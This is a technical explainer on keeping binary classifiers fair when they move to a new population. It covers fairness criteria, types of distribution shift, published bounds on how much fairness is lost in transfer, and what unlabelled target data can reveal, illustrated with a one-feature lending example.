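# Adapting a fair classifier to a new population: what labelled, unlabelled and streaming target data can guarantee

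## Fairness criteria, shifts between populations, and the labels a new domain supplies

A binary classifier is a rule that takes a person's recorded features and returns one of two answers, such as granting or refusing a loan. Fair classification is the part of machine learning that tries to keep such a rule accurate while balancing its decisions, or its mistakes, between groups such as men and women. Most methods assume that the people being classified resemble the people in the training data, but often they do not. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a disease-predicting model that is fair in one hospital and unfair in another that serves a different community. The source domain is the population behind the training data, the target domain is the population the classifier will be used on,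 and a distribution shift is any difference between the two. Adaptation means changing the classifier to suit the target, using whatever target data is available.

### Minimising error under a fairness constraint

Each person in a data set has features X, a sensitive attribute A such as sex or race, and a true label Y, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. The classifier's prediction of Y is Ŷ. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives a lending example in which X contains an applicant's income, payment history and loan amount, A is race, and Y records whether the applicant defaulted. If we reverse the label so that Y = 1 means the applicant repays, a positive prediction means the applicant gets the loan.

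An ordinary learner looks for the rule with the lowest error. A fairness-constrained learner solves a narrower problem:

minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y) subject to fairness gap ≤ ε

The fairness gap is the difference between groups in a chosen rate, and ε is the largest difference the designer will tolerate. At ε = 0 the rates must be equal, while a larger ε can allow a more accurate classifier. The learner estimates these rates from a sample, so Agarwal and colleagues increase each allowed difference slightly to account for sampling error.

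A rule's error and gap both depend on the population it is applied to. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, therefore call a rule ε-fair only with respect to a stated distribution. The same rule can be ε-fair on the source but not on the target.

A designer can impose the constraint at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data. Early methods relabelled or reweighted some examples, and newer ones learn a fair representation of the data for an ordinary classifier to use. In-processing adds a penalty or an explicit constraint to training. Agarwal and colleagues treat training as a game between two players. One picks the classifier that minimises error plus penalties for unfairness, and the other raises the penalties on constraints the classifier breaks. Averaging the classifiers over many rounds gives a randomised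 classifier whose error is close to the lowest the constraints permit.

Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, choose a separate score threshold for each group, with some randomisation where the criterion needs it. Agarwal and colleagues object that this does not always find the most accurate fair classifier, and that the decision-maker must know each person's group when deciding. The method is attractive for adaptation because it requires no retraining. But setting the thresholds requires the joint statistics of score, group and true label in the target population, so one needs either true labels from that population or a way to estimate the statistics without them.

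### Four fairness criteria

Take two groups, 1 and 2. Demographic parity asks for equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

Agarwal and colleagues describe demographic parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. The formula for demographic parity does not use true labels, so anyone who can run the classifier on target applicants and knows their groups can check it. Hardt and colleagues criticise it for ignoring labels, because a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other and still pass if the percentages matched. This could happen unintentionally if the lender had little training data on the second group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' base rates differ.

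Their own proposals bring the true label in. Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates (TPR), so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)

Equalized odds also requires the same equality among people with Y = 0, which adds equal false positive rates (FPR). A perfect predictor always satisfies both criteria. But both treat the recorded labels as correct, and Barrainkua and colleagues point out that this assumes the labels are free of bias.

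Predictive parity reverses the conditioning. Among the people the classifier accepts, it asks for the same share of true positives in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 2)

It figured in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that its error rates differed between black and white defendants, and the company behind it replied that the tool met predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. If p is a group's base rate and PPV the share of true positives among those the tool flags, then

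FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If PPV and TPR are equal across groups but the base rate p differs, FPR must differ too. In the Florida county behind the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, an imperfect tool with equal PPV and TPR would have an FPR about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

Predictive parity is also awkward to enforce. The method of Agarwal and colleagues handles constraints that are averages over a fixed set of people, such as all members of group 1 or all the repayers in group 2. Predictive parity is an average over the accepted people, who change with the classifier, so the method doesn't cover it.

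Acceptance rates and error rates are connected by simple arithmetic, which Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, put at the centre of their analysis. Within any group,

acceptance rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

An acceptance rate is thus a blend of three quantities, and a given value of it is compatible with many combinations of the three.

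### How a target can differ from its source

Write Pₛ for probabilities in the source and Pₜ for probabilities in the target. Under covariate shift the mix of people changes, but the chance of a positive label given a person's features and group does not:

Pₜ(Y | X, A) = Pₛ(Y | X, A)

A lender might see more low-income applicants after a recession, while applicants with a given income and payment history repay as often as before.

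Label shift within groups fixes the opposite conditional. Each group's base rate may change, by a different amount in each, but repayers in a group still look like the repayers in that group did before, and defaulters like the defaulters:

Pₜ(X | Y, A) = Pₛ(X | Y, A)

Asiaee and Aryan define group-conditional prior probability shift as a change in label frequencies within groups while P(X | Y) stays fixed within each group. In their example, a disease becomes more common in one demographic group for environmental reasons but not in another, and its symptoms stay the same. Ordinary label shift also keeps P(X | Y) fixed, but without reference to groups. They consider the within-group assumption most plausible when the change comes from baseline risk or exposure rather than from how features relate to outcomes.

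Concept shift means that P(Y | X, A) changes, so people in the same group with the same features have a different chance of a positive label. Barrainkua and colleagues give the example of patients whose illness progresses differently as natural resistance or the applied medication changes. Taken literally, the definition also covers most cases of label shift within groups. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. A person with the symptom has a 90% chance of being sick if half the group is sick, but only a 50% chance if a tenth is. Label shift also requires P(X | Y, A) to stay fixed, which gives an adaptation method a constraint to use that concept shift alone does not guarantee.

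Demographic shift changes only the sizes of the groups. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, consider a model that accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other. If the second group makes up a share π of the population, the overall acceptance rate is 0.8 − 0.4π, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as π rises from 0 to 1, but the fairness gap stays at 0.4. Changes in group sizes alone therefore cannot widen a fixed classifier's gap between two groups it already serves, though they do change how many people are in the group with the lower acceptance rate. The problem is worse if the target contains a group that was absent from the source, which the survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) also classes as demographic shift.

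Papers use these names differently. The 2024 survey counts any change in the distribution of X as covariate shift, whether or not P(Y | X, A) stays the same, so a guarantee proved for covariate shift in the strict sense may not cover every case the survey includes under that name. The survey also lists dependence shift, a change in the association between label and sensitive attribute. According to Barrainkua and colleagues, most shifts in practice combine several types.

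### What the target supplies

Barrainkua and colleagues first divide the methods by whether anything is known about the target. If nothing is known, the designer can only train a robust classifier, usually one that does as well as possible on the worst-case population in some plausible set. If something is known, the designer can adapt the classifier. The designer may have only partial knowledge, such as the target's group proportions or a causal diagram of which variables will change, but more often has a sample of people from the target. The setting then depends on whether the sample includes true labels, whether it includes the sensitive attribute, and whether that attribute is the same one as in the source. For example, the source may record sex when the concern in the target is race.

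Three yes-or-no answers give eight scenarios. The last column sums up how much work the survey found on each, as of 2022.

| Scenario | Same sensitive attribute in both domains | Target labels known | Target's sensitive attribute known | Methods by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many, mostly for streams |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Most of the field |
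| 4 | Yes | No | No | Few |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Few |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | None |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Few |
| 8 | No | No | No | None |

Most methods were for unsupervised adaptation, in which the target has no labels. Most of the supervised work was in online learning, where each label arrives shortly after the classifier makes its prediction. The simplest supervised case, a small fixed batch of labelled target examples, had received much less attention. A method built for a harder setting can often be used in an easier one. For example, a method that allows the sensitive attribute to differ between source and target also works when the attribute is the same.

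The 2024 survey tabulates 26 methods, 13 of which have access to some target data, but its table does not separate labelled from unlabelled data. That distinction matters a great deal for what an adapted classifier can guarantee, because equal opportunity and equalized odds are both defined using true labels.

The rows with no sensitive attribute in the target describe a situation that is more common than the small amount of work on it suggests. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, list reasons the attribute may be missing: European data-protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin and religion, people decline to answer, and US creditors must treat applicants fairly without collecting or using information about their race or sex. Without the attribute, nobody can compute a group criterion directly, so the usual approach is to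 infer the attribute from other features, with some error. *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation* (2022) does this when the source records the attribute and the target does not. Its method transfers the relationship between features and group from the source to the target, then trains for fairness on the estimated groups.

Adapting a source classifier is not always necessary. With plenty of complete, labelled target data, a designer can simply train a new fair classifier on the target. Barrainkua and colleagues see adaptation as useful when labelled target examples are few or absent, or when the sensitive attribute is missing. A sample large enough to estimate accuracy can be too small to estimate fairness. Among 500 labelled borrowers, if a tenth belong to the smaller group and half of those repay, only 25 people are left for estimating that group's true positive rate. Some shifts also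 do no harm, and their survey lists detecting the harmful ones, preferably from a small target sample, as an open problem.

### A lender with one feature

Consider a lender whose model sees a single binary feature x and accepts an applicant when x = 1. In the source domain, half the applicants in each group would repay. Of those who would repay, 80% have x = 1, and of those who would not, 20% do. Out of 1,000 applicants from either group, the lender therefore accepts 400 who would repay and 100 who would not:

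0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Both groups have an acceptance rate of 0.5, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, and in both, 80% of accepted applicants repay. The gap between the groups is therefore zero on all four fairness criteria. This is possible with an imperfect but informative model only because the two groups have the same base rate.

The lender now applies the model to a new population. Group 1 is the same as in the source. In group 2, the model accepts 380 of 1,000 applicants, a rate of 0.38. The lender knows each applicant's group and value of x but has no labels, because none of the new loans has fallen due. This is scenario 3 in the table. What can the lender conclude from the lower acceptance rate about whether the model is still fair?

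## Bounds on how much fairness is lost in moving to a new domain

The lender can see directly that the demographic parity gap has grown from 0 to 0.12, since the acceptance rates are now 0.5 and 0.38. The gaps in true and false positive rates are harder to find without labels. One approach is to prove an upper bound on the target's fairness gap, calculated from the source's gap and some measure of how much the two populations differ.

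### One divergence for each group

Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, proved bounds of this kind for equal opportunity and equalized odds. They define equal opportunity using false positive rates instead of true positive rates. In their main example, a model predicts who has a high income, and the gap is the difference between low-income men's and low-income women's chances of being wrongly classified as high-income. The source and target can have different sensitive attributes, such as sex in one and race in the other.

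Their first theorem covers every classifier in some class H, for example all linear rules. With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples,

target gap ≤ source gap + ½d₁ + ½d₂ + sampling term + λ₁ + λ₂

Here d₁ is the divergence between the truly negative members of group 1 in the source and the truly negative members of group 1 in the target, and d₂ is the same for group 2. To find d₁, consider every region R of feature space on which two classifiers in H disagree. Some share of the source people falls in R, and some share of the target people. The divergence is twice the largest difference between the two shares:

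d₁ = 2 × max over R of |Pₛ(X in R | Y = 0, A = 1) − Pₜ(X in R | Y = 0, A = 1)|

The divergence between the source and target populations is 0 if every region holds the same share of each population, and 2 if some region holds all of one and none of the other. One can estimate it by training a classifier to tell source people from target people. If the classifier does little better than chance, the divergence is small.

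The divergences appear because a group's FPR is the share of its negative members whose features fall in the region that the classifier accepts. If H includes the rule that rejects everyone, the accepted region is one of the regions R, so the group's FPR can change by at most half its divergence. The gap between the two groups' FPRs can therefore grow by at most ½d₁ + ½d₂.

The λ terms come from older theory about accuracy. Each is the sum of the source and target errors, on one group's negative members, of the classifier that does best on both domains together. A large λ would mean that no single classifier has low error on both domains. But Schumann and colleagues point out that the λ terms can be zero when only false positives matter, because a classifier that labels everyone negative makes no errors on people who are all negative.

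The sampling term allows for estimating the divergences from m people in each of four samples, one for each group's negatives in each domain:

8 × √((2D log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m)

D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class H is. For linear rules on ten features, D is 11. With 10,000 people in each sample and δ = 0.05, the term is about 1.2, which is uninformative because a fairness gap can never exceed 1. With a million people in each sample, it is still about 0.14. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which factors affect the loss of fairness than for certifying a particular classifier.

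For equalized odds, Schumann and colleagues add the gap in false negative rates to the gap in false positive rates. The resulting bound has four divergences, one for each combination of group and true label, four λ terms, and a sampling term twice as large. They conclude that a single classifier must do well on all four combinations. Bounding the two rates separately avoids this requirement, since a rule that accepts everyone makes no mistakes on the positives.

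Standard accuracy bounds compare whole populations, so a change in a small group has little effect on them. If a tenth of the population changes completely and the rest stays the same, half the divergence between the whole populations is at most 0.1. The fairness bound has a separate term for the small group, which can reach 1.

Schumann and colleagues tested the bound on artificial data with two features. The source had 900 points from a majority and 100 from a minority, and in both groups the positives mostly lay above the negatives. They trained linear classifiers on the source, then moved the minority's points in the target but not the majority's. When the minority's negatives stayed close to their source position, the gap in false positive rate (FPR) between the groups was small. When the minority's positives and negatives swapped places, the majority's FPR was close to 0% and the minority's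 close to 100%. The bound was close to the observed gap when the divergence was small, although this comparison left out the sampling term.

### Why the divergences need target labels

Each divergence compares people in the same group who have the same true label. An unlabelled target sample can show how group 2 as a whole has changed, but not which of its members are negative, so calculating d₂ from it requires a further assumption.

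Suppose half the minority in the artificial data is positive, and the positive and negative clouds, which have the same size and shape, swap places. The unlabelled points would stay where they were, so a divergence calculated on all minority members would be zero and the acceptance rate would not change. But the classifier would now accept nearly every negative member of the minority and reject nearly every positive one.

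One way around this is to collect some target labels, and Schumann and colleagues turned their bound into a training loss for that case. The other is to assume label shift within groups, which makes all four divergences zero by definition. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a fixed classifier's equalized odds gap is then exactly the same in the target domain, however much each group's base rate changes. The swapped clouds violate this assumption completely, but nothing in the unlabelled data shows it.

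### Limiting the size of each group's shift

Chen and colleagues consider any fixed classifier. They assume that each group's distribution shifts by at most some amount B, and look for the largest fairness gap the classifier could then have on the target population. The measure of distance depends on the type of shift.

For covariate shift they use importance weights. The weight ω(x) is how much more common people with features x are in a group's target population than in its source population. If a is the group's acceptance rate in the source, their bound for demographic parity with two groups is

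target gap ≤ source gap + the sum over groups of √(a(1 − a) × Var(ω))

The square root appears because a group's acceptance rate changes by the covariance between the weights and the classifier's decisions, which is at most the product of their standard deviations. This calculation doesn't use true labels, so the bound holds even if P(Y | X, A) also changes, as long as every kind of person in the target also occurs in the source (overlap).

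In the lender's case, group 2's weights are 0.38/0.5 = 0.76 for applicants with x = 1 and 0.62/0.5 = 1.24 for those with x = 0. The weights have a standard deviation of 0.24 and the decisions have one of 0.5. The bound is their product, 0.12, which exactly equals the gap the lender sees because the model uses the only feature. If applicants also differed in ways the model ignored, the weights would vary more and the bound would rise, even with the same acceptance rates.

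Equal opportunity is harder to bound under covariate shift, because a group's TPR can change when the mix of people among its positives changes. Chen and colleagues therefore find the highest and lowest TPR each group could have within its limit. The bound is the largest gap between one group's highest TPR and another's lowest. They calculate these extremes with a geometric argument and admit the resulting formula is hard to interpret.

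For label shift they measure the movement by the change in a group's base rate. Equalized odds is unaffected, and for demographic parity with two groups

target gap ≤ source gap + B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ × |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

With the lender's TPR of 0.8 and FPR of 0.2, a change of up to 0.1 in one group's base rate can widen the gap by as much as 0.06. A more accurate classifier has a larger difference between TPR and FPR, so its acceptance rates are more sensitive to base rates. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and guarantees that fairness will transfer.

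The bound is loose when both groups move in the same direction. If both base rates fall by 0.1, it allows the gap to grow by 0.12, but for the lender's model the two acceptance rates fall together and the gap does not change. Asiaee and Aryan keep the signs and get an exact formula for the difference between the groups' acceptance rates:

change in difference = (TPR₁ − FPR₁) × change in base rate 1 − (TPR₂ − FPR₂) × change in base rate 2

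A classifier with demographic parity in the source can therefore keep it in the target only if the two products are equal. An uninformative classifier always meets this condition because its TPR equals its FPR, but an informative one meets it only by coincidence. Predictive parity also depends on base rates, so this shift can easily break it too.

Chen and colleagues checked their bounds against 1,599,229 US census records from 2014 to 2018. The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute was sex. A statistical test suggested that states differed mainly in features such as race and hours worked, while within a state it was mainly the label that changed over time. The researchers therefore used the covariate-shift bounds for moves between states and the label-shift bound for moves from 2014 to 2018.

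Over time, the bound for demographic parity was higher than the real change but of the same order of magnitude. Between states, it was useful only for some decision thresholds. The equal opportunity bound overestimated the gap between states, and was tighter for more accurate classifiers. Neither assumption held exactly in the data, so even the good results are estimates without guarantees. One cannot simply add the two bounds when both kinds of shift occur. Chen and colleagues note that adding them would require information about the distributions in between.

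### Later bounds

*Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization* (Pham, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) considers a model trained on several source domains, such as patients from several US states, and used in a state that supplied no data. The bound on the equalized odds gap has three parts: the average gap in the sources, the distance from the target to the nearest source, and the largest distance between any two sources after the model has transformed the features. Each distance is again a sum over the four combinations of group and true label. Training can reduce the first and third parts, but the second depends on the unseen target.

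Exact transfer is possible in one case, when the target is a mixture of the source domains and the transformed features have the same distribution in every source for each combination of group and label.

Pham and colleagues also show that making whole populations look alike can be harmful. Suppose the base rate is 0.5 in the source and 0.3 in the target, and the transformed features have the same distribution in both. Any classifier that uses them accepts the same share of people in both domains, so it cannot match both base rates, and its error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 0.2. Their general theorem gives a much weaker lower bound, about 0.0001 in this example, so it proves that some error is unavoidable but gives little indication of how much.

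Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, calculate the worst fairness gap over all populations within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the training data. The Wasserstein distance here is the smallest average change to people's features that would turn one population into the other. They do not allow anyone's group or label to change, so every population they consider has the same base rates as the training data. Their bound therefore covers changes in features but not the label shift that Chen and colleagues study.

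The distance is also an average over everyone, so a small group can move far while the average stays small. If the positive members of one group are 2% of the population, an average movement of 0.1 is enough to move each of them by 5. Someone still has to choose the allowed distance, and without target labels they can't directly check that the real target lies within it.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Knowledge Transfer* (2026) gives a similar bound for recommender systems that transfer knowledge between domains. If the system treats similar users similarly, the target gap is at most a constant times the distance between the user groups in the target. That distance is at most the distance between the groups in the source plus the distance each group has moved. Like Chen and colleagues' covariate-shift bound for demographic parity, the bound compares whole groups without splitting them by true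 label.

Taturyan and colleagues need no target data, but they assume that less changes between domains. For equal opportunity, each group's share of the truly positive people can vary freely, but the distribution of features among those people must stay the same within each group. The overall TPR then varies by no more than the source's equal opportunity gap.

### Representations meant to be fair for every later use

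Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that transforming the data once cannot, in general, guarantee that every classifier later built on it will be fair. This more ambitious guarantee would have let a regulator release the transformed data without checking each use.

For demographic parity, the argument starts with any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others. There must be someone it accepts in one group and someone it rejects in the other. If the target population contains only these two kinds of people, half of each, the classifier accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so the gap is 1. Only a transformation that makes everyone look the same rules this out. A similar construction works for equalized odds.

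Such a target is extreme, and Chen and colleagues' bounds show that smaller shifts do limited damage. But a designer who does not know the later population cannot assume the shift will be small. Lechner and colleagues give the example of university admissions, where applicants differ between programmes and from year to year. They explain that most positive results about fair representations assume the designer has access to the population on which fairness will be measured.

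Even when the population stays fixed, a representation may be unable to guarantee equalized odds if the data has several uses. Suppose one user wants to predict who will repay a loan and another wants to predict who will finish a degree. If the representation allows perfect predictions of both, the second user could use the loan classifier to predict degrees. For both this use and the reverse to be fair, the two groups must have equal base rates on both tasks. If the base rates differ on either task, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for every classifier, unless one task's labels are the exact reverse of the other's.

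*Fair Representation* (2021) reports a more positive result, that a representation can satisfy seven group criteria exactly whenever they do not conflict with one another, and approximately when they do. The objection about changing populations still applies to any representation whose designer knows only the source population.

### When fairness in the source improves accuracy in the target

Fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy on the training population. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, examine when the same constraints increase accuracy on the target population. They assume that a classifier's average loss within each group is the same in both domains, and that only the groups' shares change.

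Suppose the source is 90% majority. An ordinary classifier has an error of 5% on the majority and 25% on the minority, while the best classifier with equal errors has 10% on both. In the source the ordinary classifier is better, with 7% error overall. In a target with equal numbers from each group its error is 15%, and the fair classifier's is still 10%. Their theorem gives the break-even point:

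majority share = (25 − 10) / (25 − 5) = 0.75

If the majority makes up more than 75% of the target, enforcing equal errors makes the model less accurate there.

For equalized odds, the assumptions are instead that the average loss within each combination of group and true label is the same in both domains, and that the most accurate classifier for the target already satisfies equalized odds. Even under these assumptions, enforcing fairness in the source can reduce accuracy in the target, as a constructed example shows. But if the overall base rate is also the same in both domains, fair training on the source finds the most accurate target classifier, however different the groups' shares of the positives and negatives are.

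This is because the constraint makes the loss on positives and the loss on negatives each equal across groups. The total loss then depends only on the overall numbers of positives and negatives, which have not changed. The full condition also allows some change in the overall base rate, provided it is too small to affect which classifier is best.

In simulations, Maity and colleagues varied one group's share of the source data and tested on a target with equal groups. The fair classifier's accuracy stayed almost constant. When the minority made up only 2% of the source, the ordinary classifier misclassified all of the minority's negatives and had an accuracy of about 75%.

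They also used the COMPAS data, with four groups defined by sex and race. On a target with equal numbers from each group, accuracy was 65.2% with the constraint and 63.4% without it. On data like the source, it was 66.0% with the constraint and 66.8% without it. Each accuracy had a standard deviation of about one percentage point across the 100 random splits. The 1.8-point gain on the balanced target is larger than this variation, while the 0.8-point loss on source-like data is about the same size as it. The researchers resampled the target to keep the overall base rate the same, as their condition requires, but a real new population might not meet that condition.

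## What unlabelled target data can and cannot reveal about fairness

The lender has already measured the demographic parity gap in the new population by counting acceptances, without any labels. Equalized odds compares error rates, and the lender cannot count errors until it knows who repays. To estimate these rates before then, it needs an assumption about how the population has changed, and different assumptions give different estimates.

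### Counting and equalising acceptances

With 1,000 applicants from each group, the acceptance rates of 0.5 and 0.38 each have a standard error of about 0.015. A 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.12 therefore runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This calculation requires no assumption about labels.

The lender can also close the gap in acceptance rates without labels. It already accepts the 380 applicants in group 2 with x = 1. If it accepts 120 of the other 620 at random, both groups have an acceptance rate of 0.5. But it doesn't know how many of the 120 will repay. About 12 will if x = 1 is as common among group 2's repayers, and among its defaulters, as it was in the source, but 24 will if applicants with x = 0 repay as often as they did in the source.

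### Three explanations for one acceptance rate

The model uses a single binary feature, x, so the unlabelled data on group 2 reveal only that 38% of its applicants have x = 1. At least three explanations fit that figure.

| Group 2 in the target | Label shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.30 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
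| TPR gap with group 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Share of accepted applicants who repay | 63% | 80% | 79% |
| Share of rejected applicants who would repay | 10% | 20% | 32% |
| Error rate | 20% | 20% | 28% |

Under label shift, TPR and FPR keep their source values of 0.8 and 0.2, so the acceptance rate can be 0.38 only if the base rate is 0.30. Under covariate shift, applicants with x = 1 still repay 80% of the time and those with x = 0 still repay 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 applicants, 304 with x = 1 and 124 with x = 0 would repay, and the model accepts the 304, which is 71% of the 428 repayers. In the concept-shift column, the base rate is still 0.5, but x predicts repayment less accurately, since 300 of the 500 repayers and 80 of the 500 defaulters have x = 1.

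A million more unlabelled applicants would make the estimate of 0.38 more precise but would not help determine which of the three columns is correct. The first two columns also have the same error rate, so even a lender who knew the model's accuracy could not tell whether the TPR gap was 0 or 0.09.

Knowing group 2's base rate would narrow the range of its possible TPRs but not determine the TPR. If half of group 2 would repay, the model accepts at most 380 of those 500 people, so the TPR lies between 0 and 0.76. Group 1's TPR is 0.8, so the gap is at least 0.04 and could be as large as 0.8.

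*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, which should reliably contain the true label for every class. For a single class, this reliability resembles a TPR because it is the share of the class's members whose sets include that class. The proof constructs two target populations with identical features. In the first, all members of a certain class lie where the classifier recognises them easily, while in the second, some lie where it does not. A method without target labels behaves the same way on both, so to be reliable on both it must return needlessly large sets on the first.

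The result applies to unrestricted shifts. Han and colleagues point out that guarantees may still be possible under covariate shift or label shift, because each assumption rules out some of the populations that would otherwise fit the data.

Knowing how the data arises can help in choosing between the covariate shift and label shift assumptions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) follows earlier work in linking covariate shift to problems where the features cause the label, and label shift to problems where the label causes the features. Diagnosis is of the second kind, because disease causes symptoms. During an epidemic, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, which violates the covariate shift assumption, but people with pneumonia may cough as often as before, so the label shift assumption can still hold.

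Lending is harder to classify. Income affects whether someone can repay, which suggests covariate shift. But missed payments may be a symptom of financial trouble that also causes the next default, which is closer to label shift.

### Covariate shift: reweighting the source labels

Under covariate shift, the chance of a positive label at each x stays the same, so multiplying each source person by the importance weight ω(x) reproduces the target, labels included:

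Pₜ(X = x, Y = y) = ω(x) × Pₛ(X = x, Y = y)

All of these probabilities are within one group. The group's TPR in the target is then

target TPR = total weight of accepted positives in the source / total weight of all positives in the source

Among 1,000 group 2 applicants in the source, 400 repayers had x = 1 and 100 had x = 0. Their weights are 0.76 and 1.24, so the target TPR is

(400 × 0.76) / (400 × 0.76 + 100 × 1.24) = 304 / 428 = 0.71

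The same calculation on the defaulters gives the FPR of 0.13.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) uses this weighting to estimate a model's average loss in an unlabelled target population. It states the overlap condition as a requirement that every weight be below some finite constant. If the target includes a kind of person who never appears in the source, no weighting of the source data can represent that person.

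Ulichney and Coston also address the case where source labels exist only for people whom an earlier decision selected. Most lenders have this problem, because they learn about repayment only from the loans they made. The remedy is to divide each labelled person's weight by the chance that someone with those features has a label. This works if that chance depends only on the recorded features and is never zero. A lender that had lent only to applicants with x = 1 would fail the second condition. It would have no repayment records for anyone with x = 0, so it could not calculate the model's TPR even in the source.

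One can also estimate the average loss by predicting each person's loss from their features and averaging the predictions over the target sample. Ulichney and Coston combine the two approaches so that each corrects errors in the other. On intensive-care records, their estimates were closer to the true target loss than estimates that corrected only for covariate shift or only for missing labels. They did not estimate fairness gaps, but a group's TPR is a ratio of two weighted averages of the same kind.

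Reweighting makes the estimates noisier, because a few people can end up with most of the weight. A standard measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Suppose 1,000 source cases contain 900 people of one kind and 100 of another, while the target is 10% the first kind and 90% the second. The weights are 1/9 and 9, and the effective sample size is

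1,000² / (900 × (1/9)² + 100 × 9²) ≈ 123

The lender's own shift is mild, and its 1,000 source cases are still worth about 945.

Fairness estimates lose more precision than this suggests, because each TPR uses only the positives in one group. If half of each kind of person in the 90/10 example are positive, the 500 positives give only as much precision as about 62 equally weighted ones. For a TPR near 0.8, the standard error rises from 0.018 to about 0.05. With errors of that size in both groups, a gap of 0.09 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Methods that use importance weights in training have the same problem.

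### Label shift within groups: which criteria survive

Label shift within groups leaves a fixed classifier's equalized odds gap unchanged. Asiaee and Aryan prove more generally that this shift doesn't change the distribution of any score computed from the features, either among a group's positives or among its negatives, so the group's TPR and FPR stay the same at every threshold.

In a test on artificial data with two features and two groups, the equalized odds gap (the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in false positive rates) stayed at about 0.03 however far the base rates shifted. The demographic parity gap ranged from near zero to over 0.2.

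Demographic parity continues to hold only if the change in base rate times TPR − FPR is the same in both groups, which is the condition given earlier. The paper calls this result an impossibility theorem. For example, if TPR − FPR is 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2, a rise of 0.10 in group 1's base rate must come with a rise of 0.15 in group 2's. Changing both base rates by the same proportion is not enough. If TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both groups, halving base rates of 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the acceptance rates by 0.18 and 0.12, which opens a gap of 0.06.

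For predictive parity the condition involves odds. Within a group,

odds that an accepted person is positive = base-rate odds × TPR / FPR

In the lender's group 2, the odds that an accepted applicant repays are 3/7 × 4 = 1.71, which is a repayment rate of 63%, compared with 80% in group 1. An informative classifier with predictive parity in the source population keeps it in the target only if both groups' base-rate odds change by the same factor.

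The theorem applies to a classifier with fixed thresholds. A designer who can move the thresholds can restore demographic parity in the target population, but choosing them well also requires an estimate of each group's base rate in that population.

### Estimating base rates without labels

The simplest estimate of a base rate is the share of people the model labels positive. For group 2 this would be 0.38, which is too high under label shift because some of the accepted applicants are defaulters. The correction follows from the formula for the acceptance rate:

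base rate = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.38 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.30

Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of labels with black box shift estimation (BBSE). They build the model's confusion matrix by tabulating how often each prediction occurs together with each true label in the source. Solving linear equations then gives the ratio of target to source frequency for each label. The method needs label shift to hold, every target label to appear in the source, and the matrix to be invertible, which for two labels means that TPR and FPR differ. The model can be biased or badly calibrated, because the method uses the confusion matrix to correct for the model's mistakes.

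A weak model makes the estimate less precise because the formula divides any error in the acceptance rate by TPR − FPR. The lender's standard error of 0.015 becomes about 0.026, and it would become 0.15 if TPR − FPR were 0.1.

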